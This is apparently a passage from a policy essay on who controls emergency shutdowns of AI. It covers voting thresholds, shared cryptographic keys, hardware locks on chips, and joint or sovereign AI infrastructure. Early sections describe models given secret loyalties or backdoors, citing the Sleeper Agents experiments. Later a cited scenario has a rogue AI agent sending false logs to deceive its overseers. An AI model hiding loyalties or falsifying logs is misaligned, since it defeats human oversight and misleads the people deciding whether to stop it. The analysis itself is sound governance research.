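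"AI-Enabled Coups" identifies three dangers. Leaders could replace people with AI systems that are personally loyal to them and would carry out illegal orders. Someone with access to the training process could give a model a secret loyalty, which it would hide until it controlled weapons or government computers. A small group could have exclusive access to AI abilities useful in a coup, such as planning, persuasion or hacking, while everyone who might resist had only weaker systems.

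No such coup has happened, and Davidson and colleagues base their argument on past coups and on what they expect AI to be able to do. The idea of a secret loyalty has some experimental support. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere trained models to write safe code when told the year was 2023 and to insert weaknesses when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. The trigger was simple, though, and a model that waited for the right political moment would be much harder to build.

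Shutdown powers could most directly concentrate control by giving one group exclusive access to advanced AI. If a president could order every private developer to suspend its best model while exempting federal agencies, the president would temporarily have the only advanced AI in the country. The order might be lawful when given. Opponents could challenge it in court, but under the Kill Switch Act the models would stay off while judges considered the case.

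Shutdown powers can also help stop a coup. If a faction in the army began using AI agents against the government, someone outside the faction would need to be able to stop those agents. Davidson and colleagues recommend giving several institutions access to the strongest systems, setting rules that forbid AI from helping with a coup, and testing AI for hidden loyalties. These measures are compatible with an emergency shutdown, provided the person who orders it doesn't also control the systems that keep running.

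### Would a race concentrate power more?

Scher and colleagues admit in their introduction that the treaty "creates some pathways for authoritarian risk", citing its central control of AI infrastructure, its monitoring of training and its tracking of researchers. But they argue that the present course is worse. If a private company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, they say, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in history, and there might be no way to take that control back. They argue that a halt would give societies time to set up institutions to prevent this. They add that governments could limit abuse by sharing control with other countries, defining the new powers narrowly and operating them openly.

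Recent trends give this some support. The largest cloud companies have increased their share of compute without a treaty to help them. Epoch AI thinks the top developers' share could grow much larger within a few years, since OpenAI and Anthropic have been adding compute faster than the world as a whole. Whoever can spend the most has an advantage in a race, and $10 billion a quarter already exceeds nearly every government's AI budget.

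The figures on models are evidence against this. If the best Chinese model is only slightly behind and open-weight models can attack a major browser, being first has not yet given anyone lasting control. Scher and colleagues would answer that superintelligence will be different, because a system that improves itself could turn a lead of months into a permanent one. They may be right, but this is a forecast about a technology nobody has built. The ten people would also rule the world only if the winner kept control of the system, which Scher and colleagues think is unlikely.

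Barnett and Scher were more cautious in their earlier work. They considered the view that many competing private developers would spread power more evenly than one national project, but called the net effect "unclear". They reasoned that AI could still produce extreme inequality, and that someone bent on seizing power could use extortion and other one-sided methods regardless of the number of developers. That uncertainty weakens the confident claim they made six months later that the default course carries far more authoritarian risk than the treaty.

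A race would probably concentrate compute and the best models, while a halt would concentrate the power to stop others and, through inspections, knowledge of what they are doing. The holders of that power would have today's AI but no superintelligence, which limits what they could do to everyone else and gives others a better chance of removing them. I think this is the best argument for MIRI's position, but it holds only if the halt also binds the states that enforce it. A halt that exempted one government's laboratories would amount to the National Project without competitors.

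The argument also does little to support a narrower emergency shutdown. A law that lets an official stop one dangerous model for a week barely slows the race, so its supporters can't defend it as a way to prevent the concentration a race would bring. They have to show that the power itself is hard to abuse.

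## Voting rules and shared keys for the decision to stop

Requiring several states or institutions to agree before anyone can use a shutdown power makes the power harder to abuse. If any k of n members can order a stop, then k members together can misuse the power, and n − k + 1 can block a stop by withholding agreement. In a group of five with a threshold of three, misusing the power and blocking a stop each take three members. If k is from 2 to n − 1, no member can do either alone.

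If either member of a two-member group can order a stop alone, either can misuse that power, and if both have to agree, either can block a stop. The council in MIRI's draft treaty would start with only the United States and China, so no voting rule could give them shared control without one of these problems. They would need at least one more member that both trusted.

### How many members should have to agree

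A higher threshold prevents false alarms but makes the group likelier to miss a real emergency. If each member decides independently and votes to stop with probability p, the chance of at least k votes out of n is:

P(at least k of n) = Σ C(n, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, adding up the terms from i = k to i = n

Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to pick i members out of n.

Take five members, each with a 5% chance of voting to stop when nothing is wrong and an 80% chance of recognising a real emergency. The figures are only illustrative, since nobody has measured how well governments judge AI incidents. There are ten ways to pick three members out of five, and the chance that a particular three are wrong while the other two are right is 0.05³ × 0.95². Ten times that is 0.113%, and the small chance that four or five members are wrong brings the total to 0.116%. The same calculation gives the rest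 of the table:

| Votes needed to stop | Chance of a false stop | Chance of stopping a real emergency | Members who can block a stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 22.6% | 99.97% | 5 |
| 2 of 5 | 2.3% | 99.3% | 4 |
| 3 of 5 | 0.12% | 94.2% | 3 |
| 4 of 5 | 0.003% | 73.7% | 2 |
| 5 of 5 | 0.00003% | 32.8% | 1 |

Requiring a unanimous vote almost rules out false stops, but it misses two in three real emergencies. The best threshold depends on how common real emergencies are and how much harm a false stop does. If the group examined 1,000 suspicious incidents, of which ten were real emergencies, requiring one vote would cause about 224 false stops, requiring two would cause about 22, and requiring three would cause about one. Going from three votes to two would add about 41 false stops for each extra emergency caught. That would be worthwhile if a stop only interrupted one developer's tests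 for an afternoon, but probably not if it switched off a service used by hospitals in thirty countries.

The calculation leaves out governments' interests. If the developer's home state always votes against stopping its own company, a threshold of three out of five catches 81.9% of real emergencies instead of 94.2%. If that state also has an ally in the group that always votes with it, the figure falls to 51.2%. If the group instead excluded the home state from the vote and required two of the other four members to agree, it would catch 97.3% of emergencies, with false stops at 1.4%. The United States, home to most of the leading developers, would presumably reject that rule.

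### When members rely on the same source

The formula works only if the members make their mistakes independently. In an AI emergency, much of the evidence would come from the developer's logs, and allied governments might get their assessment from the same American agency. If all five members follow one report, they are in effect a single voter, and the group has a 5% chance of a false stop and an 80% chance of catching a real emergency, whatever the threshold.

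Voting becomes much less reliable if the governments even occasionally depend on the same information. If all five follow one shared report in a tenth of cases and judge independently in the rest, a threshold of three gives false stops 0.6% of the time, about five times the figure in the table. If they follow a shared report in half of all cases, false stops rise to 2.6% and the group catches only 87.1% of emergencies. Requiring unanimity doesn't help much, because all five governments will vote to stop if they believe the same false alarm.

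Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American intelligence agencies got nearly all their information about Iraq's supposed mobile biological weapons laboratories from one informant, an Iraqi whom German intelligence had questioned. He later admitted he had made the story up. A vote among governments that had all heard his story would not have made it more reliable.

An AI system could deliberately mislead several voting members at once. The rogue agent in Colgan and colleagues' scenario sends out false logs, which would deceive every member that relied on them. A voting body would therefore do better to require separate kinds of evidence, such as a victim's network records as well as the developer's logs. Members could also record their own judgement before learning how the others intend to vote.

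### Orders to stop and permission to run

Under most of the shutdown powers in national laws and bills, an AI system runs until somebody orders it shut down. The alternative is to let it run only while somebody keeps renewing its permission. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) gives a practical reason for the alternative. An "off" signal can't reliably reach chips that are offline, physically shielded and in an unknown place, but such chips can be built to stop by themselves when their permission runs out.

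If an attacker cuts the members' communications, a system that runs until it is ordered to stop will keep running, while one that needs continued permission to run will eventually stop. Under the permission design, a cautious member can therefore help bring about a worldwide stop by doing nothing.

If running requires signatures from k of n members, any n − k + 1 members can stop everything by refusing to sign. With five members, that takes three refusals if three signatures are required, two if four are required, and one if all five are required. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) puts the number of votes needed to block at n − k, which is one too few. If three of five members must sign, two refusals still leave three signatures, which is enough to keep running.

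The number of signatures required to keep AI running can make a shutdown harder or easier. Aarne and Petrie suggest that a licence from any one of several major states could be enough to keep a chip running, so all of them would have to agree to shut down anyone's chips. Finke mentions the opposite arrangement, in which the members of a treaty hold keys to each other's AI infrastructure and any of them can halt development by withholding its own. The first arrangement protects users from abusive shutdowns, while the second makes a halt very easy both to enforce and to misuse.

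Permission is also slow to withdraw. A chip that received a week's permission on the morning of an attack could keep running all week, and one with a three-month licence could keep running for three months. Shorter licences would help, but members would then have to be available every day or even every hour to keep the chips running. Permission is therefore better suited to a halt than to an emergency shutdown, which still needs somebody who can give an order.

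### Separate rules for restarting

Members need different evidence to restart a system than to stop it. They may have to stop it on the basis of a few alarming logs, but by the time they consider a restart, investigators should know what went wrong and whether the repair works. It therefore makes sense to set the voting threshold for each decision separately.

Suppose the five members judge a restart as well as they judge a stop, so that each has a 20% chance of approving it while the danger remains. If three votes are enough to restart, the group will switch a dangerous system back on 5.8% of the time. Requiring four votes lowers this to 0.7%, and the group still approves 97.7% of safe restarts at the first attempt.

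The higher threshold for restarting has a political drawback. In a group of five, if two members can order a stop and a restart takes four votes, those two can keep the system off for as long as they like. In general, the members who ordered a stop can also prevent a restart whenever the two thresholds add up to more than n, the number of members. Lowering the restart threshold to three votes would avoid this in the group of five. A simple permission system always has this problem, because n − k + 1 refusals stop the chips and k signatures restart them, which adds up to n + 1.

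With a time limit, any two members could stop a system for 72 hours, after which it would start again unless a third agreed to extend the stop. Based on the figures in the table, the group would initially stop the system in 99.3% of real emergencies and keep it stopped in 94.2%, even if nobody learned anything new in three days. Most false stops would end within that time. The same two members could order another stop on the fourth day, so the rules would have to require new evidence or a third vote for a repeat. The 30-day limit on emergency changes in MIRI's draft works similarly.

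The restart rule should also specify who gets the service back, so that access does not return unevenly as it did after the June order.

### Vetoes and weighted votes in practice

The UN Security Council can impose sanctions if nine of its 15 members agree and none of the five permanent members votes against. On 25 February 2022, the day after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine began, 11 members voted for a resolution deploring the invasion, but Russia's lone vote against blocked it. A shutdown body with the same rule could not stop a system that a permanent member wanted to keep running. The UN Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain from some votes on settling it peacefully, but not from votes on enforcement.

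A veto can also keep a measure in place. The UN Security Council imposed sanctions on Iraq in August 1990 without an end date, so lifting them required a new resolution, which the United States or Britain could veto. The main trade sanctions lasted until May 2003. A veto could likewise prolong an AI halt that had no end date.

In 2015 the UN Security Council agreed to lift its sanctions on Iran, but deliberately made it possible for a single veto to bring them back. The sanctions would return 30 days after a party to the nuclear deal complained of a serious violation, unless the Council passed a resolution to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that resolution, so Iran's relief worked much like a permission that any of them could refuse to renew. Britain, France and Germany complained in August 2025. The resolution to keep the sanctions lifted got only four votes, and they returned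 in September. Russia and China refused to recognise them, but a government could not ignore a shutdown that had disabled its chips.

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) uses weighted votes instead of giving named countries a veto. A country's share of the votes depends mainly on its financial quota, which broadly reflects the size of its economy. Most decisions need a simple majority, but the most important need 85%. The United States has about 16.5%, just enough to block those decisions alone. In 2010 the members agreed to give emerging economies more weight, but the change took effect only in January 2016, because the US Congress took five years to approve it.

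Weighted votes can in principle be adjusted as power shifts between countries, whereas the Security Council has had the same five permanent seats since 1945. The IMF's experience suggests that a large member can delay such adjustments for years. In an AI body, the choice of weights would be decisive. If votes were weighted by each country's share of the world's AI compute, the United States would have about 72% of them. Under any threshold between 29% and 72%, it could order a stop alone and block any stop it opposed.

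Aarne and Petrie expect major states to insist on enough votes to block new rules, whatever the formal voting system. Otherwise the other members could combine against one major state, for example by slowing down a type of chip used mainly in that country. They suggest that smaller states could act as a single member with its own veto. This would give those states some influence, but every added veto slows agreement, and the member least worried about AI ends up setting the level of risk for everyone.

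### How chips could count the votes

A government can ignore a vote it dislikes, so some engineers want AI chips themselves to check for the members' approval. A member would sign its approval digitally with a private key, and anyone could check the signature with the matching public key.

The members can share one private key so that nobody ever holds all of it. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published the underlying idea in 1979. If the key is a number that any two of five people should be able to recover, one can draw a sloping straight line that crosses the vertical axis at that number and give each person a different point on the line. Two points determine the line and therefore the number, but one point reveals nothing because infinitely many lines pass through it. If three people should be required, a parabola can be used instead. Threshold signatures let members sign without anyone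 having to assemble the key. Each member uses its share to make a partial signature, and k of these combine into one valid signature.

Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, use a simpler method in which each member has a key of its own and the chip counts the signatures. When a new version of the chip's control software arrives, the chip:

1. computes a short digital fingerprint of the software;
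2. ignores signatures from anyone who is not on its list, and any second signature from the same member;
3. checks the remaining signatures against the fingerprint;
4. accepts the software once it has counted k valid signatures.

Separate signatures show who approved a decision, which a combined threshold signature might not. If members distrust one another, knowing who approved is probably worth the small amount of extra checking. Petrie and Aarne would also allow different thresholds for different changes, such as a large majority for a new system and a smaller one for adjusting a number within agreed limits.

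The proposal is part of a design called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEG. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes its two main parts. A "guarantee processor" sits between the AI chip and the outside world and can observe and restrict what the chip does. A sealed enclosure around the processor and the chip would detect tampering and respond by wiping the secret keys or, optionally, destroying the AI chip.

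An owner could try to avoid a new rule by never installing the software that contains it. To prevent this, each version of the software would expire, perhaps after three months, and the chip would lock unless its owner had installed a newer version.

Because the rules expire, one member could lock the world's chips by refusing to approve anything. Aarne and Petrie would therefore have the chip require signatures from all the main states for a new set of rules, but only from a majority to extend the old one. After agreeing to stricter rules, however, that majority could secretly sign an extension of the old ones and keep using them in some of their own data centres. To prevent this, Aarne and Petrie suggest storing each member's signing key in a device that numbers everything it signs and refuses to approve two conflicting versions. They leave the details to further research.

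Other designs give the members less power. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes multiparty control that requires several signatures only for starting a frontier training run, so existing services would continue during a disagreement. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) mentions licences that would let an outside inspector see what was happening but not refuse permission.

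### Buterin's weekly signatures

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, proposes a much blunter measure as a fallback in *d/acc* (Buterin, 2025). He prefers to make people legally liable for the harm their AI does. If that proved insufficient, he would equip industrial AI hardware with a trusted chip that needs three signatures every week. Each would come from a different major international body, at least one of which would have no military ties. Withholding a signature could cut the world's available compute by 90 to 99% for a year or two, to give people time to prepare for near-superintelligent AI.

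The same signatures would work for every device, so the three bodies could not keep one country's chips running and stop another's. That protects against a selective cut-off better than any voting rule. It would also make military exemptions difficult, and Buterin sees such exemptions as a weakness of shutdowns that rely on law. By contrast, in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, each security circuit sends out its own one-time number for approval, so an authority could renew some chips and refuse others.

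Buterin's switch could not stop a single rogue agent without also stopping the hospitals, banks and defenders that use the same kind of hardware, so it suits a halt but not an ordinary emergency shutdown.

Requiring all three signatures also makes the system fragile. Buterin writes that merely having the capability to stop AI would cause developers little harm, but any one body could stop nearly all the world's AI by not signing, whether through malice or by mistake. If each body failed to sign once in a thousand weeks, the chance of at least one unintended stop in a year would be about 14%. If two of the three signatures were enough, that chance would be about one in 6,400, and no single body could extract concessions by threatening a stop.

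When Senator Bernie Sanders proposed in December 2025 to pause the construction of large AI data centres, Buterin returned to the idea. He replied that preparing to cut 90 to 99% of computing power at a critical moment would be more effective, according to ChainCatcher's *Vitalik responds to the controversy over the suspension of AI center construction* (2025).

### The people who hold the keys

Splitting a key among five holders, any three of whom can use it, does little good if one government can put pressure on three of them. It could threaten them, pass a law that compels them to sign, or detain them. In a permission system, detention is enough to cause a stop, because detained holders can't renew the permission. No government should therefore have power over more than two of the holders, wherever they come from.

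The internet's address system already relies on shared keys. About four times a year, ICANN, the organisation that coordinates internet names, holds a ceremony to renew the signatures that let computers check that an internet address is genuine. Each ceremony site has seven outside key holders, and at least three of them normally have to take part. In February 2020 ICANN postponed a ceremony because a safe would not open. When the pandemic stopped most travel that spring, several holders sent their keys to ICANN's staff and watched by video, and ICANN prepared nine months of signatures instead of the usual three.

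ICANN kept the internet running in a crisis by signing keys nine months in advance. A body that licensed AI chips would be tempted to do the same, and it would then be unable to withdraw permission for nine months. ICANN's key holders come from many countries, but both of its ceremony sites are in the United States, so the American government could in principle close both.

### Flawed chips and chips without locks

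Counting signatures is technically easy, because phones and computers already check signatures on their software, but keeping the owner from bypassing the check is much harder. On a poorly protected device, an attacker can make the chip accept software without a valid signature by disturbing the voltage during the check. Petrie and Aarne knew of only four devices with the highest American rating for tamper resistance, and these were cryptographic processors, not AI chips. An enclosure for an AI chip also has to let out up to 1,200 watts of heat. Petrie and Aarne think states could probably break into the best current enclosures, though nobody knows what that would cost per chip.

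In the worst case, only one state finds the flaw. It could free its own chips from the rules and then refuse to sign for everyone else's, turning shared control into a monopoly. Aarne and Petrie concede that this possibility alone might make such an agreement unacceptable to major states. They conclude that an agreement based on checking what chips do, without locking them, would probably be more stable, because a state that caught another cheating could respond at once with its own unrestricted chips.

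Mutual suspicion could also improve the design, because two rival blocs could each build their own guarantee processor, and the chip would work only if both produced the same result. Inspectors could take apart one in every thousand finished devices to look for hidden changes. If somebody had slipped in 1,000 altered devices, these inspections would have a 63% chance of finding at least one, so the factories would need other safeguards too. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* points out that a flaw software can't repair might mean replacing millions of chips.

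Anyone who could forge signatures could keep forbidden chips running, whatever the members had decided. Petrie and Aarne recommend signatures that can withstand a quantum computer. The weaknesses in existing cryptography that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December 2026 are another reason to make the signature method replaceable.

None of these locks would affect most of the chips that already exist. In April 2025 Petrie and Aarne estimated that chips with built-in locks would replace other chips in frontier development between 3.7 and 7.9 years after a manufacturer started work. If a manufacturer started in December 2026, that would happen between 2030 and 2034. Even then, the older chips could still run copied models. Until they wear out, a stop that applied only to the new chips would give an advantage to whoever had kept the most old ones.

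Some existing chips might need only a software update to use licences like those Al Ramiah and colleagues propose. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a version that names the chip and expires on a set date instead of after a set amount of computing. Either kind would rely on whatever protection the chip already had. Petrie and Aarne also propose replacing the network cards that connect chips, which would not require a new chip design.

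Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version of flexHEG is feasible, but they expect a very high standard of physical security to take several years. In the meantime, members could still vote and send their orders to the companies that run the data centres, but this would work only if the companies and their home governments obeyed the vote.

### When the host state takes the building

A state could also send soldiers into a data centre and ignore the vote. If the chips run until somebody orders them to stop, the soldiers only have to cut the line that would carry the order. If the chips need permission to run, the state can use them only until the current licence expires, unless it can open the enclosures or get enough members to sign a new licence. Petrie and colleagues suggest that chips in countries their suppliers do not trust could also wipe the data they need to start up if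 anyone tampered with them.

This protection would make some governments reluctant to accept the chips, because foreign states could switch off their data centres even if they had broken no rule. Letting a minority of key holders block a shutdown would reassure these governments, but it could also weaken the lock after a seizure. If two of five signatures were enough to keep the chips running, a host that held one key would need only one ally to keep using a data centre it had seized.

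## Joint ownership, independent capacity and guaranteed access

Shared keys divide the decision to stop AI among several parties, but the chips still have an owner and still stand in a country whose police can enter the building. Other proposals would spread control of the infrastructure itself. States could own it together, each could build its own, or those without any could obtain a binding promise of access. The three approaches leave different people in charge:

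| | Joint institution | Independent capacity | Guaranteed access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who owns the chips | The members together | One state or its companies | A foreign provider |
| Who hosts them | One or a few members | The state that built them | Usually the provider's home state |
| Who may use the models | Members, by share or quota | Anyone the state allows | Customers in the protected country |
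| Who can stop them | The institution, or the host by force | The operator and its government | The provider and its home state |
| How a member leaves | It gives up its share or sells it back | It has nothing to leave | It ends the agreement |

### One laboratory for everyone

Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed the most centralised version in 2023. Their Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC) would be the only institution allowed to develop advanced AI. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people at most kinds of work.) Member states would jointly support it, ban advanced AI development everywhere else and share the benefits. A member that left would lose its share and no longer be bound by the ban, so the others would need some way to restrain it.

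The monopoly is deliberate, because one closely guarded laboratory should be easier to make safe than several racing each other. But joint ownership gives members little protection against the country that hosts the laboratory. In the 1970s Iran lent $1 billion towards Eurodif, a uranium enrichment plant in France, and acquired an indirect stake of about 10%. After the 1979 revolution, the new government cancelled its nuclear contracts but later asked for its share of the fuel. France refused. The two countries settled the financial dispute in 1991, but Iran never received any enriched uranium from the plant.

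Haydn Belfield, a Cambridge researcher, would leave more to national governments. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* combines national rules with three international institutions. An agency would check that each state regulates its frontier developers properly, promote research and share benefits. Under a chips agreement, only states that passed this check could import the most advanced chips. The United States and its allies would train frontier models together in a public-private partnership. The partnership would start with a pilot project, later absorb the remaining projects, and then seek agreements with adversaries.

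The agency could hold back a state by withdrawing its approval, but this would take effect slowly because the state would keep the chips it already had. The import rule might be easier to enforce than its nuclear counterpart. Belfield finds between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide for each of the goods that nuclear suppliers control, but only one to three companies at many steps of the AI supply chain.

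Cost is a large part of the case for training together. Belfield thinks a frontier training run in 2030 could use tens of millions of H100s and 5 gigawatts of power, after investments of hundreds of billions of dollars. An ally could afford only a share of that. It would then be a junior partner in a US-led project, able to give its views in meetings but with little protection against another order like the one in June. The plan also depends on frontier training continuing to need enormous, visible sites. Belfield concedes that better algorithms or distributed training would make it much less attractive.

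### The Intelsat precedent

In 2025, Will MacAskill and Rose Hadshar of Forethought suggested Intelsat as a friendlier model. The United States and a group of mostly Western countries founded this international organisation in 1964 to own a worldwide system of communications satellites. Members invested in proportion to their use of the satellites and voted in proportion to their investment. An American company, Comsat, began with 61% of the votes and managed the system. The other members resented this, and a permanent agreement that took effect in 1973 limited each member to 40% of the votes on the board.

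Because shares followed use, the American share fell as other countries made more calls, without the years of argument it takes to change IMF quotas. A member could leave at a few months' notice and settle its investment. Countries that never joined could still buy service, and everyone paid the same rate for the same kind of use. By the time governments privatised Intelsat in 2001, it had more than 140 members.

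It would be difficult to repeat this with AI. The United States accepted less than full control in the 1960s because a worldwide telephone system needs other countries to connect to. An American AI company can serve its home market without any foreign partner, and most of the world's AI compute is already in the United States. Another difference is that Intelsat's main assets were in orbit, where no member's police could reach them. Intelsat could also sell much the same satellite channel to every buyer, but security officials will not want every member to have an AI model that can break into computer networks.

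### An institution its members could switch off

The Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy, a 2026 plan addressed mainly to France, Britain and the EU, is designed to protect members from the institution they would create. An international organisation would gather most frontier compute at one or a few monitored sites, starting with existing data centres. At first, the organisation could use advanced AI only for limited purposes, such as making AI safe and strengthening defences. Members would run approved applications on its machines and later regain control of more compute under quotas that took account of population and need.

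The organisation could cut off members that broke the rules. A minority of members, perhaps 30%, could also stop the organisation by triggering remote shutdown controls on the chips. If that failed, any state with the means could bomb the data centres, which would be built far from cities for this reason. Leaving would be dangerous for a state that kept its chips, because the others could use the same measures against it.

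This check would work best if the organisation openly did something that many members thought dangerous. In a body of 40 equal members, 12 could end a training run the same day, and the other 28 could not overrule them.

The power to shut down the chips would be much less useful against unfair treatment. Suppose the managers gave three large members better models than everybody else. The other members could shut down the chips, but they would lose their own service too, and the shutdown would not give anyone a fairer share. Their threat to do so would also become less credible as their hospitals and ministries came to rely on the organisation.

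Before the members could act, they would have to discover that there was a problem, and the organisation itself would run the monitoring. Managers who wanted to hide something could send reassuring reports, much as the rogue agent in Colgan and colleagues' scenario falsified its logs. The plan provides for oversight by national authorities, but that would help only if their inspectors were present in the data centre and could read the raw records.

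The staff who maintain the chips would have the best opportunity to disable the members' controls, and the sealed hardware that might stop them is years away. If the controls were disabled, the members' remaining option would be to bomb the data centres. Most members would have no missiles that could reach Nevada or Inner Mongolia, and those that did would have to fire them at a nuclear power. Only a few heavily armed states would therefore hold the last check on the organisation, and even they might not dare to use it against the strongest hosts.

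The plan borrows its early structure from the European Coal and Steel Community of 1952, in which a strong central executive, the High Authority, answered to a council of governments and a parliamentary assembly. This check worked in 1959, when the governments refused the High Authority emergency powers to limit coal production. But the mines belonged to companies on national territory, not to the High Authority, so a government in dispute with it could still heat its hospitals. Governments would find it much harder to refuse a body that held most of the world's frontier compute.

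### What independence would take

States could instead build their own data centres and models. On 3 June 2026, nine days before the order against Anthropic, the European Commission published a Tech Sovereignty Package. According to SEMI Europe's *June EU Policy Brief* (2026), it includes a second Chips Act, a Cloud and AI Development Act and a strategy for open-source software. Europe starts far behind. The Heinrich Böll Foundation's *Canada and Europe need to build a firewall against US tech coercion* puts the American share of Europe's cloud services at over 70%. It also cites a prosecutor at the International Criminal Court who lost access to his email account after the United States imposed sanctions.

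Locating a data centre in Europe does not by itself change this, because the US government can still give orders to an American operator or model developer. A European operator that holds the weights of the model it runs is in a much better position. It would still need American-designed chips to expand and to replace old ones, but a chip embargo would take years to have a serious effect, while access to a model can be cut off in an evening. That extra time is probably the most valuable thing a middle power can buy.

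Analysts disagree about how much independence to buy. *Get over your X*, from the European Council on Foreign Relations, recommends "just enough" capability in space, chips, cloud computing and AI. It opens with an imagined executive order of November 2026 that lets the US president shut down American digital services abroad. The real order came five months earlier and relied on existing law. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* proposes that middle powers pool whatever needs scale but keep control of how they use it. They would concentrate on areas such as health care, transport and critical infrastructure, where control matters more than cost.

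A complete European stack, from chips to applications, would cost far more. In *The sane insanity of digital sovereignty*, Kilcoyne cites a demand from the stack's supporters for €300 billion of spending. Kilcoyne opposes the idea, accepting that every country has good reasons to hedge but fearing that if they all do so, they will break up an integrated digital economy.

Even that might not produce a frontier model. Europe's best-known developer is the French company Mistral. *Europe frets over American AI as the tech world descends on France* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that critics elsewhere in the EU consider one national champion a weak basis for the continent's independence. Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, told the 80,000 Hours podcast that middle powers would need some 3 million of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips and about $500 billion over four years to build a competitive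 model together.

Leicht's project would be another joint institution, but without the United States. Its members would ideally be the EU, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, South Korea and Japan. They would pay into a shared fund at the start and could not get the money back, so no member could profit by leaving. A company run like an American AI lab would build the model, and each government would deal with it through a single appointed representative.

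Leicht does not expect this to happen. The project would need American chips and, at least at first, American coding agents, so Washington could stop it early or retaliate through trade or intelligence. Each delay also makes the project more expensive, by perhaps $100 billion in the first six months, and Britain, South Korea and Japan may prefer to rely on their own relations with Washington.

In October, Reiners described the EU and Canada as looking to band together to gain bargaining power and explore alternatives to American AI. Each could host backup capacity for the other. If a data centre in Frankfurt failed, for example, one in Quebec could take over its work for a European hospital. This would help against accidents and against disputes involving only one of them, but it wouldn't help much if both used the same American model.

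Open-weight models cost much less than any of this. A state that keeps a copy and enough chips to run it can keep using it whatever happens in Washington or Beijing. The best such models are Chinese. Tom Reed, Leicht's interviewer, asked why allies shouldn't build their own models and stay a few months behind the frontier. Leicht replied that every dangerous ability would then reach terrorists and rogue states about four months after American companies developed it, leaving defenders very little time. He also doubted that a follower could keep up once the leading companies stopped showing the world their best models.

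### The price of dispersal

A monopoly weakens as more states acquire chips and models, but more states must then agree to a coordinated shutdown. Suppose a stolen model is running in several countries, and each government has a 95% chance of stopping its copies within a day. The chance that every government succeeds is about 86% with three countries, 60% with ten and 21% with thirty. Real governments would not be equally capable or act independently, but a single failure would still be enough to keep the model running.

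The same arithmetic favours customers. If each of three suppliers has a 5% chance of cutting off a hospital in a given year, and the hospital can switch freely among them, its chance of losing all three that year is about one in 8,000. This holds only if the suppliers answer to different governments. Three American companies count as one supplier here because they could all receive the same government order.

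On these figures, going from one independent source to three makes the hospital 400 times safer. Going from three to thirty adds almost no noticeable benefit for the hospital, but cuts the chance of achieving a complete shutdown from 86% to 21%. A few independent centres of frontier AI would therefore be a better compromise than one in every country, at least for emergencies, though the countries without a centre would presumably disagree.

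Spreading AI capacity to more countries also hinders an emergency shutdown more if those countries publish model weights than if they host closed models under licence. Nobody can stop the copies once weights are published, but if Germany and Canada each host a closed model, their governments know which companies to call. States could reduce the harm by attaching duties to new capacity, such as a domestic shutdown law, a contact who can be reached at any hour and a register of the companies that run the most capable models. A European data centre with those duties might even make an emergency shutdown easier than it is now, because someone local could lawfully carry out a request from abroad.

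Dispersal is a more serious problem for a halt on development, because each independent project adds a site to inspect and gives another government something to lose by agreeing.

### The trusted partner scheme

A promise of access looks cheaper than joint ownership or independence because the infrastructure already exists. The idea came up at the G7 summit in Evian in June, while Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were offline. Leaders discussed it mainly with Commerce Secretary Lutnick, on the sidelines of the opening dinner, according to a Reuters report in Arab News, *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access to cutting-edge US AI models* (2026). Selected partners would get advanced American models, partly to strengthen their cyber defences against rivals such as China. The National's *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs* (2026) quotes the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, as saying the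 technology's potential "should be available for all countries".

On the last day, the heads of several AI companies joined the leaders for a session on access to frontier models, according to the G7 Research Group at the University of Toronto. But The Next Web's *G7 leaders weigh a ‘trusted partners’ route to America’s top AI models* called the talks exploratory, and no scheme had been published by October.

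One of Reuters' sources said the partners could be countries or companies. If Denmark were the partner, its government could decide which hospitals and utilities got the model and would have standing to complain if the service stopped. If the partners were companies, a Danish bank might get the model while the national health service did not, and the government would have no say. Anthropic's existing programme, Project Glasswing, resembles the company version because it gives Mythos to selected organisations. After the controls ended, the company and the administration continued with plans to add 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026). The Commerce Department kept the power to withdraw access again.

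Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, told Axios that trusted partners should help design the controls instead of having them imposed. Even a close partner currently has no such right. The Trump administration had informally asked American developers not to share new models with Britain's AISI before release, and it dropped the request just as informally in October, according to a Telegraph report in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

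### What the EU asked for in Pax Silica

The EU sought firmer terms when it joined Pax Silica, the American-led supply-chain initiative. According to Agence Europe's *EU Member States set to authorise Commission*, the European Commission told member governments beforehand that the declaration was not legally binding, would leave the EU free to make its own rules, and would complement the G7's work. Some governments feared that Washington would try to divide them, so the Commission promised to consult them throughout.

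The Commission said it was joining on the understanding that an EU–US joint statement of August 2025 already guaranteed access to advanced semiconductors, and that it would seek confirmation that no export restrictions would apply. This was a generous reading of the joint statement, in which the United States commits only to try to facilitate exports of AI chips once Europe has adopted matching security requirements, and promises nothing about models. The EU signed on 25 June, according to the European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026), but its envoy did not get the guarantee he had asked for.

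A. J. Bhadelia, who handles government affairs at the Canadian AI developer Cohere, told Axios that many governments' attitude was to work with American technology where they could and "build around" what they couldn't.

### What a binding guarantee would have to say

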